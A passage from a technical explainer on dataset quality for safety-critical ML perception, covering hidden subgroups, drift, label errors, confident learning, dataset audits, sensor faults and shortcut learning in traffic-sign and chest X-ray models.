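4. The researchers assigned the remaining 10%, the test images, to these groups and compared the classifier's performance in each group with its performance on all the other test images.
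5. They checked which recorded attributes, such as sex or the angle of the X-ray, were unusually common in each group, and looked at sample images.

In step 3, the algorithm judges how well an image fits a group by multiplying three quantities:

fit = share of images in the group × likelihood of the appearance × (likelihood of the prediction)^γ

The exponent γ sets the weight of the classifier's prediction. The original method, Domino, also uses the correct labels. Bissoto and colleagues left them out so that a hospital could apply the method to X-rays that no one has yet diagnosed.

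The algorithm produced 15 groups, with accuracy ranging from 61% in the worst to about 90% in the best. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, the range was narrower, from 80% to 94%. Part of this difference comes from the method. The algorithm groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, so it tends to put high-scoring images together. In any such group, the classifier will find nearly all the sick patients and clear hardly any of the healthy ones. In the worst group, it called almost every X-ray positive, and it was right 61% of the time because 61% of the patients had an enlarged heart. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that these patients share a medical or photographic trait, and the researchers could not find one.

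The researchers noticed many pacemakers in the second-worst group's images. The dataset's records did not mark these pacemakers, and the researchers suspected that the classifier was relying on them. Retraining with extra weight on this group raised balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. The pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test images, so the gain could be due to chance.

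Real data have no list of true groups, as *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) points out, so it is hard to know whether an algorithm has found the right ones. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built a test with known groups by giving X-rays a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, both or neither. The algorithm separated all four groups. On the real images, however, the groups changed when the researchers replaced the second network with one trained on biomedical material. The performance gaps were similar, but four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. Because the groups can change with the network, a team should treat them as suggestions for where to look for poor performance.

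For the sign detector, the same procedure might group images taken through a wet windscreen, a condition missing from Hawkins's six features. The team could then add this condition to the list and count it like the others. But slice discovery only sorts images the team already has, so it can't find a group of snow-covered signs if no one photographed any.

### Unequal error between groups of people

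When the subgroups are groups of people, one group may face more risk than the others. Bissoto and colleagues also compared the classifier's results by recorded patient attributes. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with enlarged hearts that the classifier identified, and specificity is the share of other patients it correctly cleared.

| Patients | Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
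|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 13,134 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Female | 9,127 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Up to age 60 | 10,032 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| White | 12,635 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Black | 1,164 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 2,418 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Normal body mass index | 6,492 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Body mass index over 40 | 711 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

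The classifier was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. It missed fewer enlarged hearts among Black patients (40% against 57%) but raised more false alarms (11% against 6%). Which group is worse off depends on whether a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary examination does more harm, so a safety requirement has to specify which error it limits. The classifier did worse for older patients on all three measures.

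Patients over 60 account for more than half of the test images, and the training images come from the same collection, so a shortage of images doesn't obviously explain the results by age. X-rays of older patients may be harder to read. The study establishes only associations, so it can't show whether the data caused these results.

In automated driving, the clearest difference is that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li and colleagues labelled people in 8,311 street images by gender, age and skin tone, then ran eight detectors on the images. The proportion of people missed was about 20% higher for children than for adults. Children are smaller and fill fewer pixels, so more training images of them might close only part of the gap. The study had about 20,000 labels for age but only about 3,500 for skin tone, so differences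 by skin tone are harder to establish.

Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for products on the market. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age subgroups.

### Data that have aged

A dataset that covers every condition when a team finishes it can still become insufficient as the world changes. Engineers call such a change drift. It can affect what the inputs look like, how often each kind occurs, or which output is correct.

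In September 2023, for example, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most lit urban streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Images from before that date show the old mix of speed signs. On streets without signs, where a system might infer the limit from the street lamps, the correct limit changed even though the streets looked the same. A manufacturer can also cause drift by fitting a new camera, which makes older images less like the ones the model will receive.

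*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* groups methods of detecting drift by whether they need labels. While the car drives, a monitor can work without labels by calculating how far the numerical descriptions of recent images have moved from those of a reference set, tracking whether the model's confidence is changing, or running a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data. The paper also recommends checking accuracy, precision and recall later on labelled samples, broken down by scenario to show where performance has dropped.

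Signals of the first sort can reveal a new camera or an unfamiliar sign design, but not the change on Welsh streets without signs, where the images look the same as before. Only new labels, or a person assigned to track changes in traffic law, would expose that error. Confidence is also an imperfect guide because a network can misclassify a sign missing from its training data with high confidence.

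The measures that compare a dataset with its target can also compare it with recent driving, if P stands for the recent shares. Suppose 20 mph signs made up 30% of the 20 and 30 mph signs in the training data and now make up 80% on the road. The divergence D is 0.53, which counts as a failure on the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose. But the detector may still read both signs as well as before, since their frequencies hardly affect its output on a clear image. The hundredfold shortage of heavy rain could be far more dangerous, yet it gave a D of only 0.036. The size of the drift is therefore a reason to investigate, but the harm has to be measured separately.

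A standard significance test is even less suitable for large fleets. The chi-squared test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference between two distributions, and with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. If heavy rain made up 1% of the reference data, a test on a million independent new images would flag a share of 1.03% as significantly different. Stefani and colleagues therefore dropped the test and kept Cramér's V, which divides out the sample size.

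Coverage measures can show which conditions are new. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used such measures to predict how well a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. A team can treat last month's driving as the second dataset and list the pairs of feature levels that occur in it but not in the training data. The team can then collect or synthesise images containing those pairs. Someone has to record the rain, light and damage in the new images too, and the comparison will still omit any feature that was missing from the original list.

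## Wrong labels and damaged records

New images of a condition missing from the dataset help only if their labels are right. If an annotator overlooks a stop sign in heavy rain, training treats the image as a road without a sign and penalizes the detector for reporting one. Recording faults can damage an image or its position data even when the annotator makes no mistake.

### Kinds of label error

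Some label errors are random, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong menu item, which could happen with any image and produce any label. Others are systematic, meaning that the same kind of image repeatedly gets the same wrong label. For *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 tissue images and found more wrong labels among images of mucus, connective tissue and lymphocytes than among the other five tissue types.

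In object detection, annotators can also miss an object or draw its bounding box badly. Hawkins covers bounding boxes in a separate dataset requirement, DR3. One participant in the interview study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) warned that underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance.

Competent annotators can also disagree. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work, and that different readers disagree in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. Extra care reduces careless errors but can't resolve the ambiguity of a blurred image. Some teams therefore store a soft label, which gives the share of annotators who chose each class.

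### Why the pattern matters more than the number

Suppose 100 of 1,000 stop-sign images have the wrong label. If the errors are random, each of the other 42 classes gets two or three of these images. About 90% of the labels are still right for every kind of stop sign, so a model that fits the data will still recognize stop signs, with slightly less confidence.

Now suppose that all 100 errors fall on the 120 stop signs partly covered by branches, because annotators mistook most of them for no-entry signs. Since 83% of these 120 labels are "no entry", a model that fits the data well will report no-entry signs there. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the detector now fails almost every time a branch partly covers a stop sign. Random errors also do harm when examples are scarce. If the dataset has only four images of heavy rain, mislabelling one makes a quarter of those examples wrong.

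Missing labels can also distort test results. Suppose 1,000 test frames each contain a stop sign within 80 metres, but annotators overlooked 100 of the signs because they were small or half hidden. The detector finds 870 of the 900 labelled signs but only 30 of the other 100, since signs that are hard for people to see are often hard for the detector too. Its measured detection rate is 870/900, or 96.7%, which satisfies SR1, but its true rate is 900/1,000, or 90%, which does not. The test also counts the 30 detections of unlabelled signs as false alarms. If the annotators had instead overlooked 100 signs at random, the detector would have found about 810 of the 900 labelled signs, so the measured rate would also have been about 90%.

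### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so developers look for a short list of suspects. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method for classification labels:

1. The developers split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate until every image has a probability for each class. These predictions are "out of sample", so the model can't simply return a label it has memorised.
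2. They set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on images labelled as that class.
3. They count an image as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, they choose the most probable. If none does, they leave the image out of the count.
4. They scale up the counts for each given label to match the number of images with that label. Dividing by the size of the dataset gives the estimated joint distribution, which is the share of images with each pairing of given and true label.
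5. They rank the images by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, and review those with the lowest scores.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.9 for 30 mph signs and 0.7 for 50 mph signs. An image labelled 30 with a probability of 0.76 for 50 counts as a 50. An image labelled 50 with a probability of 0.8 for 30 doesn't count as a 30, although 30 is the most probable class, because the model usually gives 30s a higher probability than that.

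| Given label | Images | Counted as 30 | Counted as 50 | Estimated true 30s | Estimated true 50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1,000 | 760 | 40 | 950 | 50 |
| 50 mph | 500 | 4 | 396 | 5 | 495 |

By this estimate, 55 of the 1,500 labels (3.7%) are wrong, and 50 of those label 50 mph signs as 30 mph. The developers would review the 55 most suspicious images.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, even when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the individual image. The stop signs behind branches break this assumption. The model learns to classify them as no-entry signs, so the method would rank the 20 correct labels as more suspicious than the 100 wrong ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*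 (2021) also found a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and those that people recognised.

### Audits of widely used datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit. It used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten common test sets of images, text and sound. Crowd workers then checked the flagged examples, or a random sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the workers confirmed 2,916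 errors among 50,000 images. The error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

The workers agreed on the algorithm's replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers reached no majority. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models. On the mislabelled images, however, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. A test set with enough such errors would therefore favour the wrong model.

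Driving datasets have many missing labels, though the number depends on what annotators were required to label. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Under their default criteria, 228 pedestrians had no label and 156 had badly fitting boxes. The number of unlabelled pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size, the required certainty and how they treated regions that KITTI had exempted from labelling.

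*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit. Some annotators marked every possible object with a point, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each object. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the number of original labels. The lenient criteria include objects of any size if the soft label gives their class at least 50%. The strict criteria require 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels.

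| Dataset | Missing, lenient | Missing, strict | Misplaced box, lenient | Misplaced box, strict | Wrong class, lenient | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the strict criteria, missing labels are the main source of error only in Cityscapes, and misplaced boxes are more common in the other three datasets. Penquitt and colleagues nevertheless call missing labels the main source of error in all four. Safety engineers can choose between the criteria based on the safety requirement. SR1 covers stop signs within 80 metres, so every such sign needs a label, however few pixels it fills.

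Confident learning compares classes, so it can't find an object that has no label. Teams can instead run a detector and review confident detections that match no existing box. In the 2026 audit, ranking these detections by confidence outperformed three purpose-built methods. At its best setting on KITTI, it found 62% of the real errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on simulated errors and reports better results than earlier methods on real errors too, but the audit did not test this method.

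In medicine, missing labels often come from written reports. Software turns a radiologist's report into labels, so a condition the report leaves out can be labelled absent. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Puche-Sarmiento, D'Souza and Osorio-Valencia, 2026) compared such labels in the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR with experts' readings of the images. The labels identified only 1% of the enlarged hearts that the experts confirmed, mostly because the reports didn't mention them. The experts saw an enlarged heart in nearly half of the studies labelled "No Finding".

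*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports, and its answers matched the existing labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologists judged the model correct in 72 of 97 general disagreements and 91 of 99 disagreements about swollen lymph nodes. This method corrects labels that misrepresent the report, but it can't recover findings that the radiologist never wrote down, which were the main problem in MIMIC-CXR.

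### Automatic labelling

Large pretrained models can now draw many of the labels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* cites a reduction of up to 33–36% in manual effort when annotators start from outlines drawn by SAM2, a general segmentation model, and accuracy is close to that of fully manual work. It also warns that people are slow to review such labels because the model's errors are hard to predict.

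When a single model labels all the data, one mistake can affect every image of a sign, whereas a misunderstanding by one of 50 annotators who share the work equally affects about 2% of them. A model that learned from German roads might, for example, label every British national-speed-limit sign as the similar German sign that ends all restrictions. Automatic labelling can also prevent developers from filling a gap in coverage. If the labelling model misses signs in heavy rain, the rainy images that developers add will train the detector to miss those signs too. If the same model labels the test data, the test will count those misses as correct.

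A human reviewer may not catch the error, because people tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by asking annotators to classify the same objects with and without a proposed class. The proposal raised support for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, and a statistical correction reduced this increase to 7.2 points. Theproposal had no such effect for KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart.

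Quality checks therefore work best when some reviewers start from the image alone. For *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, a reviewer checked every detected box in a sample of frames and drew a box around any road user, traffic light or stop sign without one. The reviewer also watched short clips to see whether each box stayed on the same object. A review sample needs enough labels from each dangerous condition. If 1% of the images show heavy rain, a random sample of 300 labels would include only about three from those images.

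Software can do some of the checking. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a pipeline built from SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, and OpenCLIP, which matches images to words. The pipeline can check far more images than people can, but two related models may make the same mistake. The paper also gives an example rule that every image must have annotations. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails this rule, but a frame with three signs and only two boxes would pass.

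### What relabelling achieves

Cleaning training labels has improved models in experiments, though the gains on real errors look modest. Northcutt and colleagues report that removing suspected errors from ImageNet before training moderately increased accuracy. Their method, confident learning, did better than seven others on CIFAR-10 with artificially switched labels. That comparison favours confident learning, because the chance of a label being switched depended only on its class, as the method assumes.

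Correcting test labels can change a detector's score more sharply. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues found that the average precision of YOLOv8-L fell from 74.7% with the original labels to 26.7% with the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and moved from fourth place to first among six. YOLOv8-L had trained on KITTI's labels and had probably learned to ignore objects left unlabelled in that dataset. Rankings changed less on the other datasets.

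How a team chooses labels for review also affects the score. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, three epidemiologists re-examined images from a test for the parasite that causes Chagas disease, without seeing the original labels. They agreed with the model's result on 6 of its 11 apparent false alarms and 3 of its 33 apparent misses. They also rejected the original label on 5 of 20 images that had been both labelled and classified by the model as parasite-free. A team that reviews only disagreements misses such errors, and its corrections can only raise the model's score.

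Cheap relabelling can make a dataset worse. Penquitt and colleagues compared several ways of checking bounding boxes against their most careful labels for KITTI. The cheapest, in which 11 people answered the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred errors, more than it removed. The question leaves it unclear whether someone sitting on a bench or riding a bicycle counts, and KITTI has a separate class for each. Asking first whether the object was a human, and then what the person was doing, gave better results. The wording alone doesn't explain the improvement, because asking two questions also produced twice as many answers, and the reference labels came from those same two questions.

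Careful labelling is slow. The reference labels took about 229 seconds of annotators' time per box, not counting the removal of duplicates. At that rate, labelling one box in each of the sign detector's 41,600 development images would take about 2,640 hours.

More answers from annotators don't help if the classes overlap. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile", and a missile is a projectile. They also found two separate ImageNet classes for the same swimsuit. Developers need to rewrite the labeling guideline before they relabel such data. For traffic signs, for example, they would have to decide whether a sign counts if it is seen from behind or reflected in a shop window.

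### Damage outside the labels

A recording can be faulty even when its label is correct. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues), a guide to failure analysis from the automated-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, lists several causes, including sensors that record at slightly different moments. A car moving at 30 metres per second (67 mph) travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. If the camera and the distance sensor are 50 milliseconds out of step, the recorded position of a sign can be wrong by more than the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows. The guide recommends time-stamping the data and synchronising the sensors as they record.

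Wrong calibration has a similar effect. If the camera's recorded direction is off by one degree, a sign 80 metres away appears about 1.4 metres to one side of its true position. When the same car records the training and test data, the reference positions in both contain the same error, so a good test score doesn't rule the error out. Comparing distances from a laser scanner with those from a pair of cameras can expose the fault, and the guide suggests marking the affected data for correction.

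Recorders also lose messages. A lost frame leaves a gap, and it can also shift labels onto the wrong images if software matches labels to images by order instead of by timestamp. Buffering and resending messages recovers some of the lost data. Firmware updates can change a sensor's data format or resolution partway through a collection, which developers can catch by checking each file against a fixed specification.

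Dirt on the lens distorts images, and comparing them with earlier recordings can reveal it. If the car will sometimes drive with a dirty lens, it is better to keep some of these images and record the dirt as a condition than to delete them all.

Compression saves storage, but lossy methods discard information. Some lossy methods guarantee that no value changes by more than a set limit, and lossless methods restore the original exactly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* recommends training one model on the original images and another on compressed ones and comparing their results, with separate tests for rare dangerous cases. The sign detector would also need a separate test for distant signs, because they fill only a few pixels. The paper also calls for compressing the training, validation and test data in the same way. This keeps the three sets consistent, but if the car's detector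 receives uncompressed frames, the test data should include some of those too.

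## Misleading correlations, and test data that hide them

A dataset can cover every condition, carry correct labels and contain no damaged images, and still produce an unsafe model. If nearly all the stop signs in a dataset stand beside country roads, a model can get most of its answers right by detecting roadside hedges instead of the signs. Engineers call a correlation spurious if it holds in the dataset but does not reflect what the model is supposed to recognise. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a spurious cue and fails once the cue is removed, reversed or carried into a new setting. A dataset can also contain a spurious correlation that does not affect the model.

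### How a model learns a shortcut

Training favours weights that lower the average loss, whichever features they respond to. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a "simplicity bias" in deep networks, which tend to rely on easy features when several predict the label. For example, a hedge that fills half the image is easier to learn than the outline of a small, distant sign.

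In an invented example, developers collect 1,000 images of stop signs and 1,000 of no-entry signs:

| | Country road | Town street |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 950 | 50 |
| No-entry sign | 50 | 950 |

A model could ignore the sign and report a stop sign on every country road and a no-entry sign on every town street. It would be right for 1,900 of the 2,000 images, or 95%, and would identify 950 of the 1,000 stop signs, which matches the 95% in SR1. But it would get all 50 stop signs in towns wrong. If half the signs of each type on the car's routes are in towns, its accuracy on the road would be 50%, no better than guessing.

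A real detector would use both the sign and the background. If the two provide independent evidence, a model that fits these data well will in effect calculate

odds of a stop sign = likelihood ratio of the sign's appearance × likelihood ratio of the background

A town background is 19 times as common with no-entry signs as with stop signs, so its likelihood ratio is 1/19. The background, like the frequencies of different signs, hardly matters when the image is clear. But if rain has blurred the sign and the first ratio is only 10, the odds of a stop sign in a town are 10/19, a probability of 34%, and the model classifies it as a no-entry sign. Without the misleading correlation, the probability would be 91%. The shortcut therefore does the most harm in rain, glare and darkness, when the sign is hard to read.

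Collecting ten times as many images on the same routes would give 9,500 stop signs in the country and 500 in towns. The extra examples may help the network learn the sign's shape, but the ratio is still 19 to 1, so the best-fitting model relies on the background as much as before. The developers need more stop signs in towns, or a training method that gives the existing town examples more weight.

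### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Part of this difference arose because Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

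The researchers trained a network on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The AUC was also lower within each of the two training hospitals, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps to rank a mixture of images from both, but not images from just one, so the network had probably learned to use the hospital as a clue. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images but only 20% of their other images. A rule that ranked the test images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

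To check whether the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. In each group, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
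| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the same hospitals, but it did no better on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent decline in the last column could be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant for all four unequal groups.

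Another network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. It divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of those regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

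Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive held the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

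### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Zech's network had about seven million weights. Developers now often start from much larger networks pretrained on broad collections of data, and these also show signs of relying on shortcuts.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models pretrained to match X-rays with text. Five did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The sixth showed no such gap, but it was close to guessing on a separate set of X-rays, so the result is little evidence that it avoids this shortcut.

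In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal outputs of one of these models, MedCLIP. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 they cite for an older network on images from the same collection. The drain labels are too unreliable to show that the newer model is safer. Software had labelled the drains in images without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected contained a drain despite being labelled as having none. According to the labels, drains appear in 63% of the test images with a collapsed lung and 46% of those without, which would make a drain a weak clue to a collapsed lung.

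In pathology, foundation models convert microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers, which other developers use to build diagnostic tools. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that these lists cluster by medical centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the medical centre could be identified from the lists with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models studied, and that diagnostic errors tended to involve images from the same centre.

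Later comparisons use a robustness index, which measures whether an image's nearest neighbours in the model's output share its biology or its hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark for this index with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites an evaluation of 20 models in which none was fully robust, although models with more training data tended to score higher. Larger training sets may include more hospitals, so this trend doesn't show that more data from the same hospitals would help. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found no uniformly robust model. Models that gave biology more weight lost less performance to shortcuts.

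Driving models often use the car's own motion as a shortcut. Cars usually keep moving much as they were, so a model given the current speed and recent path can predict the next few seconds without using the camera. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes this as driving "by inertia" and warns that it fails when a sudden change is needed. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models can get competitive scores using only the car's motion and navigation instructions.

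He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from a driving model built on Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained network for images and text. When they compared the model's planned path with a human driver's recorded path, removing the image raised the average error by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. When the model drove a simulated car, removing the image lowered its safety score by 14.6%, and in one scenario the car no longer slowed for a stationary vehicle.

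The simulator results are hard to interpret because the model collided in 76.6% of scenarios even with its camera, greatly reducing the image's resolution lowered the score more than removing the image did, and shuffling large blocks of the image raised the score by 8%. The comparison with recordings is clearer, because the model could score almost as well on them without the camera image. A good score on recordings is therefore weak evidence that the model uses its camera.

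### Finding a shortcut

**Data from another site.** Testing a model on data from a new hospital or city can expose a shortcut if the correlation is absent there, as it was in Indiana, but it won't expose a shortcut that works everywhere. Hospitals generally treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains may score well at a new hospital and still be of little use for finding untreated cases in an emergency department.

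A model's score on outside data can also change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a pneumonia model's AUC was 5–11% higher on outside images than on images from its own source. The outside set had more images on which human readers agreed, and these were easier to classify. An outside test set with unusually clear images could therefore hide a model's reliance on a shortcut.

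**Errors by subgroup.** If developers suspect a particular cue, they can calculate the error rate in each cell of a two-by-two table. In the invented example, this would reveal the failure on stop signs in towns. The method requires enough images in the smallest cell and a record of whether the cue appears in each image. If there is no such record, developers have to search for hidden subgroups. Pedersen and colleagues tried to compare two makes of scanner, but the test images from one make included only four collapsed lungs. A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. For example, patients with drains may have larger collapses, which would be easier to see even without the drain.

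Counterfactual edits change one part of an image and keep the rest, which gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one of six findings, such as a lung mass, to normal chest X-rays. They compared the predictions of four pretrained models, two of them foundation models, before and after the edit. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. In Ark+, one of the foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

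Some of these increases may have been correct, because the generator often added more than the researchers requested. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but they also saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images meant to show each of the other findings. The generator may also leave traces that people can't see but a model can detect. For traffic signs, developers could paste the same stop sign into town and country scenes, though they would have to check that the model wasn't reacting to the edges of the pasted sign.

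A simpler edit is to hide the part of the image that should matter. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still classified chest X-rays well with the lungs masked out. If a detector still reports stop signs after developers blank them out, it must be using something other than the signs.

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It works well for a small, visible cue such as the metal token, but is less useful when the cue is spread across the image, as the signs of the hospital were in Zech's study. The map also shows only where the evidence is, so a highlighted lung could mean that the model detected disease or a scanner's noise pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research showing that networks can exploit cues that are not obvious to people.

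**Information inside the model.** Developers can check whether a model's internal outputs reveal the source hospital or the patient's sex. Plots are a poor way to do this. Sourget and colleagues saw no pattern by sex when they plotted the outputs of their six models in two dimensions, yet a small neural network recovered the patient's sex from the full outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97. Recovering such information doesn't prove that the model uses it for diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment that suppressed the hospital signal in a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnostic performance didn't depend on the hospital signal.

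### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

A random split gives the test set the same correlations as the training set. If developers set aside 20% of the 2,000 sign images, the test set will contain about 190 stop signs on country roads and 10 in towns. The model that uses only the background will again score about 95%. The validation set has the same mix, so selecting models by validation score can favour one that relies on the shortcut.

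Leakage is a separate problem, in which information passes from the training data to the test data and inflates the results. Video is a common cause. Suppose the camera records each sign in 20 frames and developers randomly assign 20% of all frames to the test set. For any test frame, the chance that the other 19 frames of the same sign are also in the test set is 0.2¹⁹, or less than one in ten trillion. Practically every test frame therefore has a near-copy in the training set, and the model can succeed by memorizing the sign and its surroundings.

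The same leakage occurs in medical data if X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and test sets. Zech and colleagues kept each patient's images in the same set, so their network's high internal score did not come from recognising patients. Preventing leakage does not remove a correlation that the training and test sets share.

Pretraining can cause leakage that the current developers didn't create. Cooke and colleagues note that all but one of the models they compared had been trained on the same NIH collection with different splits, so some test images had probably been used in training. They think the reported scores are likely overestimates.

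### The same streets in training and testing

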